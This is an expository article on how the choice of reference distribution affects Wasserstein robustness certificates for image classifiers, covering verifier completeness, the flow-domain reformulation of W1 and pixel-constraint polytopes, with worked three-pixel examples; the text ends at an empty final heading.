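# How the choice of reference distribution affects robustness certificates for neural networks

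## What a robustness certificate proves and where a distribution enters it

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's decision stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input. The usual setting is image classification, where a network computes a score for each possible class from the brightness of each pixel, and the class with the highest score is its decision. Even when a network is very accurate on ordinary images, a change too small for a person to see can often change its decision. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

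Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues described the problem around 2013. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, describes how researchers then repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they withstood the known attacks, until stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weakened them. A failed attack proves little, because the next one may succeed. A certificate covers every image in the set, including those nobody has tried, but it does not establish that the network's decision is right. If a network classifies a handwritten 7 as a 1, a certificate for that image guarantees only that the network classifies every image in the set as a 1.

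### Exact radius, certified radius and attack distance

The set in a certificate is normally a ball containing all inputs within some distance of the given one. The exact radius is the distance from the given input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. It depends only on the network, the input and the distance measure. The certified radius is the largest distance within which a particular method proves that the decision is constant, so it also depends on the method.

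The certified radius from a sound method is at most the exact radius, because a valid proof cannot cover an image that breaks the claim. If an attack finds an adversarial example, its distance from the given image is at least the exact radius, because the nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away than one already found. The exact radius is usually unknown, and an analyst knows only that it lies between these two values.

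That interval can be wide. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares its two ends on a rotation task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network that predicts a number instead of a class. Over 82 inputs, the attack's distance was on average 3.4 times the certified radius, and most of the ratios fell between two and five. The average excludes another 18 inputs on which the attack reached its search limit of five pixels, which are the cases where it had to go farthest. Some of the gap may also come from attacks that missed a closer adversarial example, so the ratio doesn't measure how loose the certificates were.

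### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns either "robust" or "not verified". It is sound if it never returns "robust" when the network classifies some input within the radius differently. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves robustness whenever robustness holds, and incomplete if it may fail to do so.

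Papers define completeness differently. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, call a verifier complete if every answer of "not verified" means that an adversarial example exists. In their terms, a sound verifier whose proofs are deterministic produces no false positives, and a complete one also produces no false negatives. Brau and colleagues also require a complete verifier to supply the adversarial example. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, define complete methods only as those that can always prove the absence of adversarial examples. They don't specify what such a method returns when an adversarial example exists. The difference is mostly in phrasing, because if a sound method always halts and always succeeds where a proof is possible, its failure shows that an adversarial example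 exists.

The proof usually uses a margin, which is the score of the network's chosen class minus the score of a rival class. If the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive for every rival, the ball contains no adversarial example. A complete verifier determines whether this minimum is positive. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the minimum, which takes less computation. If the true minimum is 0.4 but the computed bound is −0.1, the verifier returns "not verified" even though the network is robust on that ball.

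With a complete verifier, bisection can therefore find the exact radius to any precision. It tests a radius, halves the remaining interval according to the answer, and repeats. Ten calls to the verifier shrink the interval by a factor of about a thousand. With an incomplete verifier, bisection can underestimate the radius, because a negative answer may mean either that the input is not robust or that the bound was too loose to show that it is.

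### Why anyone accepts an incomplete method

Complete verification takes a lot of computation, and better programming will probably not remove the underlying difficulty. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which of these two cases applies to each ReLU, the network becomes linear and easy to analyse. But *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

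*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The argument translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Each network input stands for a variable, groups of ReLUs compute whether each clause holds, and the output reaches the number of clauses only if all of them hold. A fast method for deciding which outputs the network can reach would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

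Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and checking it, but did not show that a suitable input has a description short enough to guess. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each unit is on, then solve an ordinary linear program. They also correct the encoding of true and false as real numbers. The original conclusion still holds, and they strengthen it by showing that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

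In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) distinguishes searching for an input that produces a forbidden output, which is NP-complete, from proving that no such input exists, which is co-NP-complete. One adversarial example is short, conclusive evidence against robustness, but no comparably short evidence for robustness is known in general. Wurm also reports a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, adding small random noise to every weight does not make sound and complete verification fast on average. The hardness therefore does not depend on a few contrived networks with finely tuned weights.

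Approximating the radius is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the size of the smallest adversarial change to within a factor that grows like a logarithm of the problem's size. Li and colleagues, who draw on this work, state that this result holds unless P equals NP.

These results concern the worst case, and Katz and colleagues did prove useful properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tool builders now compete every year, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. But a complete verifier still has to split the problem into cases whose number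 can grow exponentially, while an incomplete verifier replaces the splitting with a relaxation that takes polynomial time (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). For networks of a practical size, the certified radius is often all that anyone can compute.

### Images as distributions and the distance W1

All of this holds for any measure of distance between images. Most work uses the Lp distances. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L1 is the sum of all the changes, and L2 is the Euclidean distance. All of them treat an image as a list of numbers and ignore each number's position in the grid.

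Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed the Wasserstein distance as an alternative. It compares probability distributions, so an image must first be converted into one. For a grey-scale image, this means dividing each pixel's brightness by the sum over all pixels. A strip of three pixels with brightness 6, 3 and 1 becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). "Distribution" here means only that the entries are non-negative and add up to one, not that the image is random.

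The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, between two such images μ and ν is the least total of mass times distance moved when one turns into the other:

W1(μ, ν) = min over Π of Σ Π(a, b) · d(a, b)

The sum runs over all pairs of pixels. Π(a, b) is the nonnegative amount of brightness that moves from pixel a to pixel b. The amounts leaving pixel a must add up to μ(a), and the amounts arriving at pixel b must add up to ν(b). Wegel and colleagues define the ground distance d(a, b) as the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the two pixels, whereas Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance. Levine and Feizi (2019) note in *Wasserstein Smoothing* that the two distances differ by a factor of at most √2 on a flat image.

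An optimal plan for turning the strip (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the third, two steps away, so W1 is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. For a single row of pixels, W1 also equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two strips' running totals, a shortcut that Levine and Feizi use. The running totals are 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, and the differences 0.1, 0.1 and 0 again give 0.2. Turning the original strip into (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) moves 0.1 only one step, so W1 is 0.1. In both comparisons one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1, so every Lp distance is the same. W1 is twice as large in the first because the brightness moves twice as far.

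The argument for using W1 is that it assigns a small distance to a slight shift of an image, which is the kind of change a classifier ought to tolerate. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right changes individual pixels as much as possible, so the L∞ distance is large, but the W1 distance is small because each bit of brightness moves only one pixel. Turning all the pixels slightly greyer has a small L∞ distance but a large W1 distance, because brightness has to move across half the image.

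Wong and colleagues also showed that ordinary networks are not robust to such changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, their attack cut a network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% within a radius of 0.1, which corresponds to moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel. Retraining on adversarial examples raised the accuracy under attack to 76%. But Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, then applied a stronger attack to the same retrained network. At one radius, the original attack had left its accuracy at 82%, and the new one reduced it to 20%.

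Hu and colleagues found a second problem, which matters for reading any certificate under W1. Dividing an image by its sum discards its total brightness. When they divided every MNIST test image by 30, the normalised images stayed the same, so the W1 distance was exactly zero, but Wong and colleagues' robust network misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. Hu and colleagues therefore require the altered image to keep the original's total brightness. Dimming doesn't affect a network that only receives normalised images, but for any other network a W1 certificate covers movements of brightness and not dimming.

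### Four chosen distributions

Normalising an image involves no choice, since the image determines its own distribution. Certification methods bring in other distributions, and these the analyst has to pick. There are four places where this happens:

- **The reference distribution.** Levine and Feizi, and after them Wegel and colleagues, describe every image by the flow of brightness that turns one fixed reference image into it. Any normalised image will serve as the reference, for instance one with all its brightness on a single pixel.
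- **The smoothing distribution.** In randomized smoothing the decision is a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and someone has to decide what noise to add. Brau and colleagues describe the common Gaussian version, while Levine and Feizi use Laplace noise.
- **The assumed or nominal distribution of inputs.** Some guarantees concern inputs drawn at random, or data distributions close to a nominal one. Wong and colleagues separate their work on this ground from that of Sinha and colleagues, who use the Wasserstein distance to shift the whole data distribution instead of a single image.
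- **The evaluation set.** Papers summarise certificates over many inputs, often as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Brau and colleagues define the underlying quantity, robust accuracy, over a data distribution that researchers can reach only through a finite test set.

For each of them, we should ask whether a different choice would change the claim being proved, change only how tight the proof is, or change nothing.

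*ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking networks after a compiler has optimised them, gives an example of a changed claim. In one test, it shifts each pixel of a small patch independently and uniformly at random, and returns a radius that holds in a probabilistic sense. This radius was smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded on only 57% of inputs with one compiler and 64% with another. On the rest, it reached or passed a distance at which a failure was already known. This would be an error in a certificate that covers every input in a ball, but it does not contradict a claim about random shifts, because the few harmful directions can have a very small probability. Changing the distribution of the shifts would change the claim.

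A change in tightness is much less serious. If two sound methods certify radii of 0.2 and 0.3 for the same network, image and distance, both results are true and the analyst can keep the larger. This is valid only when both numbers are lower bounds on the same exact radius.

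## Describing images as flows from a reference distribution

Most certification tools are designed for Lp balls. Checking whether an image lies in such a ball takes only a sum or a maximum over its pixels, while checking a W1 ball requires solving an optimisation problem over transport plans. Levine and Feizi avoided this by describing the difference between two images as a list of movements of brightness between neighbouring pixels. In this representation, W1 becomes an L1 distance, for which certification methods already existed.

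### Moving brightness only between neighbours

W1 allows brightness to move directly between any two pixels. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a transport plan between two images has 784² = 614,656 entries. Ling and Okada (2007), in *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison*, proved that moves between neighbouring pixels are enough to compute W1 if the ground distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps. They wanted to compare histograms of small image features, not to study robustness. Matching two images with 300 features each takes 90,000 comparisons, which was impractical with the algorithm then in use.

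Suppose a plan moves 0.1 of brightness to a pixel two columns to the right and one row down. The distance is three steps, so this move adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the plan's total of brightness times distance. Moving the same 0.1 one step at a time takes three moves that add 0.1 each, which is also 0.3. We can therefore replace every long move with a chain of one-step moves without changing the total. Brightness that stays in place adds nothing, so we can leave it out. The smallest total among plans made only of one-step moves is therefore no more than W1.

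The minimum cost of a one-step plan is also no less than that of an ordinary transport plan, though this is harder to prove. In a one-step plan, brightness can pass through a pixel on its way to another, which an ordinary plan doesn't allow. Ling and Okada remove these stopovers one at a time. Where a pixel both receives and sends brightness, they take the smaller of the two amounts and send it straight from its origin to its destination. By the triangle inequality, the direct move costs no more than the two moves it replaces. They repeat this until every pixel only sends or only receives, which gives an ordinary plan that costs no more than the one-step plan. The two minima are therefore equal.

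For MNIST, this leaves 3,024 variables, one for each direction between each pair of neighbouring pixels. In Ling and Okada's tests, their algorithm's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of histogram bins, while the older algorithm's grew faster than the cube.

The same reduction works on any graph where the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) treat W1 on a graph as the problem of finding the flow along its edges that moves mass the least total distance. The straight-line distance between pixels doesn't meet this condition, because a diagonal move has length √2 while the two one-step moves that replace it have a total length of 2. Levine and Feizi therefore certify a radius for the step-counting distance and divide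 it by √2 when they compare their results with the attack by Wong and colleagues, who use straight-line distance.

### Net flows and the map Δ

Ling and Okada use two non-negative amounts for each pair of neighbouring pixels, one for each direction. Levine and Feizi replace them with a single signed number, the net flow, which is positive when brightness moves right or down and negative when it moves left or up. A flow δ is the complete list of these numbers, and the flow domain is the space of all such lists. An MNIST image has 28 × 27 horizontal pairs and the same number of vertical pairs, so its flow domain has 1,512 dimensions.

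Tracking only the net flow between two pixels doesn't change the minimum cost. If 0.3 moves right and 0.1 moves left between them, the net flow is 0.2 to the right, and the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Conversely, any signed flow corresponds to a set of one-way movements with the same total cost.

The map Δ applies a flow to an image. If δ→(i, j) is the net amount that moves from the pixel in row i and column j to its right-hand neighbour, and δ↓(i, j) is the net amount that moves to the pixel below, then

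Δ(x, δ)(i, j) = x(i, j) + δ→(i, j−1) − δ→(i, j) + δ↓(i−1, j) − δ↓(i, j)

Each pixel's new brightness is its old brightness plus what arrives from the left and from above, minus what leaves to the right and downwards. At the edges of the image, the terms for missing neighbours are zero. Each flow coordinate is added to one pixel and subtracted from another, so the total brightness stays at one. A pixel's brightness can still fall below zero if its net loss exceeds its old brightness. Wegel and colleagues call a flow feasible if it leaves no pixel with negative brightness.

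Flows add up. Applying δ and then δ′ gives the same result as applying their sum once:

Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′)

This holds because Δ only adds and subtracts flow coordinates. It holds even if the intermediate result has negative pixels.

Together with Ling and Okada's result, this description gives a new formula for the distance. Write ‖δ‖₁ for the L1 norm of a flow, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. Levine and Feizi prove that

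W1(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁ over all flows δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′

At least one such flow always exists, so the minimum is never over an empty set. For example, we can spread the brightness of each pixel of x over the whole grid in the proportions of x′ and then break every move into single steps, though this can move brightness farther than necessary. For the earlier strip (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and its altered version (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the flow is (0.1, 0.1), since 0.1 crosses each boundary between pixels. Its L1 norm is 0.2, which matches the W1 distance computed from the transport plan.

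### Fixing a reference distribution

So far, a flow has described the difference between two images. If we take the reference distribution R as a common starting point, we can use flows from R as coordinates for each image. A flow of the image μ is any δ with Δ(R, δ) = μ.

The three-pixel image μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) can be described as a flow from R = (1, 0, 0), which has all its brightness in the left pixel. Turning R into μ requires moving 0.8 from the left pixel to the middle one and 0.3 of that on to the right one, so the flow is (0.8, 0.3). For a single row, the running totals used earlier for W1 also give the flow. Each coordinate is R's total up to the corresponding pixel boundary minus μ's, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

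Other references give other flows for the same image. Applying each flow to its reference gives μ every time:

| Reference R | Flow of μ | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.3) | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−0.2, −0.7) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | about (0.133, −0.033) | 0.333 − 0.133 = 0.2 | 0.333 + 0.133 + 0.033 ≈ 0.5 | 0.333 − 0.033 = 0.3 |

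For a robustness certificate, we need the distance from μ to other images, which we get by subtracting flows. The L1 norm of a single flow in this table is the distance from R to μ, which doesn't matter for robustness. Let ν = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which is μ with 0.1 moved from the left pixel to the right one. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the flow of ν is (0.9, 0.4). Subtracting the flow of μ leaves (0.1, 0.1), whose L1 norm of 0.2 is the W1 distance between μ and ν.

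### Rewriting the first layer of the network

A network trained on images takes pixels as input. To certify it in the flow domain, we need a version that takes flows instead and gives the same predictions. Wegel and colleagues build this version by changing only the first layer.

They use the fact that Δ is affine in the flow, meaning that it multiplies the flow by a fixed matrix and adds a constant:

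Δ(R, δ) = R + Aδ

The matrix A has one row for each pixel and one column for each pair of neighbours. Each column has −1 in the row of the pixel that loses brightness when the coordinate is positive, +1 in the row of the pixel that gains it, and zeros elsewhere. For three pixels in a line, the rows of A are (−1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). Multiplying A by the flow (0.8, 0.3) gives (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), and adding (1, 0, 0) gives μ. For MNIST, A has 784 rows and 1,512 columns, but only 3,024 of its entries are non-zero.

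Suppose the network's first layer multiplies the image by a weight matrix V and adds a bias b. If we insert R + Aδ in place of the image, the layer computes

V(R + Aδ) + b = (VA)δ + (VR + b)

This is again an ordinary first layer, with weights VA and bias VR + b. The later layers are unchanged. Given any flow of an image, the rewritten network computes the same scores as the original network given the image. The method works for fully connected, convolutional and other networks whose first operation is affine.

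For each unit in the first layer, the new weight on a flow coordinate is its original weight on the pixel that gains brightness minus its original weight on the pixel that loses it. If a unit gives two neighbouring pixels the same weight, moving brightness between them does not affect that unit.

For example, a one-layer network might choose class A if the middle pixel is brighter than the left one and class B otherwise. Its score is the middle pixel minus the left one, so V = (−1, 1, 0) and b = 0. For μ, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With R = (1, 0, 0), the new weights are VA = (2, −1) and the new bias is VR + b = −1. The rewritten network computes the same score, 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3. The first weight is 2 because moving brightness from the left pixel to the middle one lowers the left pixel and raises the middle one by the same amount.

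### From a ball of flows to a ball of images

Wegel and colleagues then prove that certifying the rewritten network in these coordinates also certifies the original network on images. Let δ be any flow of the image μ. If the rewritten network makes the same decision for every flow at an L1 distance below ε from δ, then the original network makes the same decision for every image at a W1 distance below ε from μ.

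To prove this, take any image ν with W1(μ, ν) < ε. Among the flows that turn μ into ν, choose a shortest one and call it η. By the formula for the distance, ‖η‖₁ = W1(μ, ν), which is below ε. Additivity then gives

Δ(R, δ + η) = Δ(Δ(R, δ), η) = Δ(μ, η) = ν

so δ + η is a flow of ν. Its L1 distance from δ is ‖η‖₁, so it lies inside the ball of flows on which the decision is constant. The rewritten network therefore makes the same decision at δ + η as at δ. These are the original network's decisions for ν and μ, so the original network assigns both images to the same class.

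In the example above, the weights on the two flow coordinates are 2 and −1. Changing the flow by a total of r changes the score by at most 2r, which happens when the whole change is on the coordinate with the larger weight. The score starts at 0.3, so it stays positive as long as r is below 0.15. By the theorem, 0.15 is a certified radius under W1. It is also the exact radius, since moving 0.15 from the middle pixel to the left one produces (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), where the score is zero and the network switches to class B.

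No flow in the ball produces an image outside the W1 ball, because a flow from μ to another image can't be shorter than the W1 distance between them. But the ball can also contain infeasible flows, which produce arrays with negative pixels, and the rewritten network classifies these arrays too.

The analyst chooses R, computes a flow for each test image, rewrites the first layer, and passes the flows and the rewritten network to an existing L1 method. The returned radius holds under W1 for the original images and network.

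A cruder way to get a W1 certificate is to apply an L1 method directly to the pixels. Moving an amount of brightness by at least one step contributes at least that amount to the W1 distance between the images and changes their L1 distance by at most twice that amount. Hence, as Levine and Feizi show, two images within W1 distance ρ/2 are within L1 distance ρ. An L1 certificate of radius ρ is therefore also a W1 certificate of radius ρ/2.

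The drawback of this shortcut is that L1 ignores how far brightness moves, so the L1 ball includes many images far outside the W1 ball. A network that fails on any of them can't get the certificate.

The loss appears if we change the small network to compare the right pixel with the left one. Its score for μ is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The largest pixel weight is 1, so the certified L1 radius is 0.1 and the shortcut gives a W1 radius of 0.05. The weights on the flow coordinates are (1, 1), so certifying in the flow domain gives a W1 radius of 0.1, twice as large. For the first network, which compares two neighbouring pixels, both methods give 0.15.

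Wegel and colleagues also use the flow domain for attacks, searching for an adversarial example by following the gradient of the network's margin there. When a step leaves the permitted ball or produces an infeasible flow, they move to the nearest permitted flow. This correction takes much less computation than the corresponding one in Wong and colleagues' attack, which works on the images themselves. In initial experiments with at most 30 iterations, the new attack was about 160 times faster per image, but the changes it found were around 1.2 times larger under W1, so its upper limit on the exact radius is somewhat looser. Wegel and colleagues note that they have not evaluated the attack thoroughly.

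### Why a two-dimensional image has many flows

For a single row of pixels, R and μ determine the flow completely. The leftmost pixel has only one neighbour, so the first coordinate of the flow must account for that pixel's whole change in brightness. Once we know this coordinate, the change in the second pixel determines the second coordinate, and so on along the row.

In two dimensions, flows can contain loops. In any 2×2 block of pixels, we can move 0.1 from each pixel to the next one clockwise. Every pixel loses 0.1 and gains 0.1, so the image stays the same, but four flow coordinates change. This movement is called a circulation, and adding any amount of it to a flow of μ gives another flow of μ.

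Ling and Okada point out that only N − 1 of the equations for N pixels are independent, because the total brightness is fixed. For MNIST, that gives 783 equations for 1,512 unknowns, so each image corresponds to a 729-dimensional set of flows, with one dimension for each of the 27 × 27 blocks of four pixels.

Even the shortest flow isn't always unique. Suppose R has all its brightness in the top left pixel of a 2 × 2 image, and μ has 0.4 there, 0.3 in the top right and 0.3 in the bottom right. The 0.3 that ends up in the bottom right pixel can go right and then down, or down and then right. Both flows have an L1 norm of 0.9, and they differ by a circulation of 0.3 around the block.

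Converting images into flows requires a rule that selects one flow for each image. Wegel and colleagues adapt the construction in Ling and Okada's proof. They first compute an optimal transport plan from R to μ. For each amount in this plan, they move along the row to the destination's column, adding the amount to every horizontal coordinate on the way, or subtracting it when moving left. They then do the same down or up the column to the destination. In the 2 × 2 example, this rule chooses the flow that goes right first.

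Even with this rule, the result can depend on the program that computes the transport plan, because several plans may be optimal. Peyré and Cuturi give an example with the four corners of a square. Half of the brightness starts in each of two opposite corners and has to move to the other two. It can travel along the two horizontal sides or the two vertical ones, and both plans are optimal.

None of this affects the validity of a certificate, since the theorem holds for any flow of the image, whether or not the transport plan is optimal. If R has all its brightness in one pixel, the only possible plan sends each pixel its share from that pixel, so the analyst doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem.

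### Colour images

Wegel and colleagues work with grey-scale images and say their results only partly carry over to colour. Levine and Feizi give the red, green and blue channels of colour images separate flows. This fits the attack by Wong and colleagues, which does not move brightness between channels. Levine and Feizi divide the image by the sum over all three channels and consider only altered images in which each channel's total is unchanged. The optimisation then splits into three independent problems, and W1 is the sum of the smallest L1 norm from each channel. A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image needs 1,984 flow coordinates per channel, or 5,952 in total, for 3,072 brightness values.

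A certificate of this kind doesn't cover a change of tint, however small, that turns some of the red brightness into blue. Flows within the channels also preserve each channel's total, so from a given reference distribution R we can only reach images with the same three totals, and most photographs in a collection have different ones. We can solve this by rescaling the three channels of R to match the image under test. The theorem still applies, because every altered image the certificate must cover has those same totals.

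## Complete and incomplete verifiers in the flow domain

A certificate from the flow domain can fall short of the exact radius for two reasons. The ball of flows may contain flows that don't produce a real image, so the method has to prove robustness for more flows than necessary. The verifier may also be incomplete, so it may fail to prove robustness that does hold, and a complete verifier fixes only this second problem.

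### A ball that contains impossible images

We can study the effect of the region alone with a network that has no ReLUs, because a simple formula then gives its lowest margin over an L1 ball. Take the three-pixel image μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) again, with a new one-layer network that chooses class A whenever this margin is positive:

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₃ − 0.2

Here x₁ and x₃ are the brightness of the left and right pixels, and g(μ) = 0.5. With R = (1, 0, 0), the rewritten network has weights −2 and 1 on the two flow coordinates and a bias of 1.8. For the flow (0.8, 0.3) it computes −1.6 + 0.3 + 1.8 = 0.5, which equals g(μ).

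Changing the flow by a total of r lowers the margin by at most 2r, so the decision is constant for r below 0.25. No method can certify a larger radius on the ball of flows, because the flow (1.05, 0.3) is 0.25 away and its margin is zero. But applying this flow to R gives (−0.05, 0.75, 0.3), which is not an image, because the change subtracts 0.25 from the left pixel of μ, which has a brightness of only 0.2.

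If pixels can't be negative, the left pixel can lose at most 0.2. Moving all of that to the middle lowers the margin by 0.4, to 0.1. Moving another 0.1 from the right pixel to the middle brings the margin to zero at the image (0, 0.8, 0.2), whose W1 distance from μ is 0.30.

No image closer than 0.30 has a margin of zero. Let a be the net amount that moves from left to middle and c the net amount that moves from right to middle. The margin falls by 2a + c = a + (a + c). Since a is at most 0.2 and a + c is at most the total distance moved, lowering the margin from 0.5 to zero requires a distance of at least 0.30. The exact radius is therefore 0.30, while the plain ball certifies only 0.25.

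In this example, negative pixels appear only after a fairly large change. MNIST digits, however, have a black background. A black pixel has zero brightness, so any net outflow from it is infeasible. Wegel and colleagues note that a random flow in the 1,512-dimensional flow domain is almost never feasible.

### The polytope of feasible flows

The array R + Aδ is an image if its entries add up to one and none of them is negative. A flow never changes the total, so the only condition left to impose is

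R + Aδ ≥ 0

which is one linear inequality for each pixel. With R = (1, 0, 0), the three inequalities are 1 − δ₁ ≥ 0, δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 0 and δ₂ ≥ 0. The flow (1.05, 0.3) violates the first one.

Linear inequalities can also describe the L1 ball. For each flow coordinate, we add a variable that must be at least as large as both the coordinate's change and its negative. We then require these variables to sum to at most ε. For MNIST, this takes 3,025 inequalities, and constraints on the pixels add another 784. A bounded region described by linear inequalities is called a convex polytope.

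Wegel and colleagues prove that certifying the rewritten network on this polytope is enough for a W1 certificate. The earlier proof for the plain ball still applies because it used only flows that produce real images, and the polytope contains all of these.

A linear classifier illustrates the gain, since both radii can be computed directly. On the plain ball, the radius for each rival class is the margin divided by the largest absolute weight that the margin puts on any flow coordinate, and the certified radius is the smallest of these. With the pixel constraints, the radius is the solution of a linear program. In this example, the constraints increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.2 in the three-pixel case.

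One example isn't enough to show how large the gain typically is, and Wegel and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. There may also be no gain, as with the earlier network that compared the middle and left pixels, for which the plain ball already gave the exact radius of 0.15.

### Why a complete verifier on the polytope is exact

Let δμ be a flow of the image μ, and consider all feasible flows at an L1 distance below ε from it. These flows produce exactly the images at a W1 distance below ε from μ, which we can show in two steps:

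1. Every such image has a flow in the set. The proof for the plain ball already found a flow inside the ball for each of these images, and that flow is feasible because an image has no negative pixel.
2. Every flow in the set gives such an image. A feasible flow produces a real image, whose W1 distance from μ can't exceed the flow's L1 distance from δμ.

The rewritten network's decision is therefore constant on this set if and only if the original network's is constant on the W1 ball. A complete verifier certifies every ε up to the exact radius and, because it is sound, no larger ε.

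On the plain ball, the second step fails because an infeasible flow doesn't produce an image. A complete verifier correctly reports that the rewritten network changes its decision at (1.05, 0.3), but this doesn't show that the decision changes on any real image. An analyst can check by converting the nearest counterexample back into pixels. If no pixel is negative, the counterexample is a real image at the certified distance, so the radius is exact.

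We can compare the two kinds of looseness at a radius of 0.28, where the three-pixel network is robust. A complete verifier on the polytope finds the lowest margin over real images, which is 0.02. On the plain ball, the lowest margin is 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06, so even a complete verifier returns "not verified". Suppose the network had ReLUs and an incomplete verifier's bound on the 0.02 margin were 0.05 too low. It would compute −0.03 on the polytope and also fail, even though the polytope is the right region.

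### The seven combinations

Wegel and colleagues classify the possible methods by three choices: whether to impose the pixel constraints, whether to repeat the calculation with several reference distributions and keep the largest radius, and whether to use a complete or an incomplete verifier. These give eight combinations, but they count seven because a complete verifier on the polytope returns the exact radius for any reference distribution.

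| Pixel constraints | Best of several references | Verifier | Whole method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Yes | No | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| No | Yes | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Yes | Yes | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| No | No | Complete | Incomplete |
| No | Yes | Complete | Incomplete |
| Yes | Not applicable | Complete | Complete |

Only the last combination is complete. The one before it pairs a complete verifier on the plain ball with a search over references, but this search can't improve the result. Changing the flow of μ by η produces the array R + A(δμ + η) = μ + Aη, which doesn't depend on R. The ball therefore contains the same arrays for every reference, so a complete verifier always returns 0.25 in the three-pixel example. In Wegel and colleagues' experiment with an incomplete verifier, however, the radii for individual images differed between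 references.

### Whether FROWN can take the polytope

That experiment used FROWN, an incomplete verifier that Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Fastened CROWN*. Wegel and colleagues name it as a method for convex polytopes, but the published algorithm works only on Lp balls. It uses linear relaxations to find a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, and then minimises this function over the ball. For an L1 ball of radius ε, the minimum is

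value at the centre − ε × largest absolute weight

This formula doesn't apply to the polytope, so adding the pixel constraints would require replacing it with a linear program. Lyu and colleagues use such a formula for the upper and lower bounds of every unit after the first layer, and they recompute the bounds while gradient descent adjusts the relaxation. The modified method would therefore have to solve a great many linear programs.

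Lyu and colleagues also tested a method that solves linear programs containing the whole relaxed network. On an MNIST network with five layers of 20 units, it certified an average L1 radius of 4.22 in 195 seconds per image, while FROWN certified 4.08 in 1.7 seconds. With 100 units per layer, the linear programming method had not finished a single image after 6,000 seconds. Linear programs containing only the input region would be smaller. The slower method could take the pixel constraints directly, though, since they are also linear inequalities.

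Wegel and colleagues probably ran their own experiment on the plain ball, since they write that changing the reference altered only the first layer's bias, whereas with pixel constraints it would also have altered the inequalities.

There is a cheaper way to use the constraints with a tool that accepts only L1 balls, though Wegel and colleagues don't try it. Since x₁ is never negative in a real image, g(x) is at least

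g(x) − x₁ = x₁ + x₃ − 0.2

For μ, this smaller function equals 0.3, and its weights on the flow coordinates are −1 and 1. It stays positive on the plain ball for every radius below 0.3, so g is positive for every real image in that range, and a method for plain balls has certified the exact radius.

More generally, we can subtract any non-negative multiple of any pixel from the margin and still get a valid certificate. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, and for a linear network the best choice of multiples always recovers the exact radius. A network with ReLUs would need an extra connection that carries the pixel values to the output, so that the verifier can bound the margin and the pixels together. The certificate could still be loose because the verifier is incomplete.

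### How complete verifiers work on the polytope

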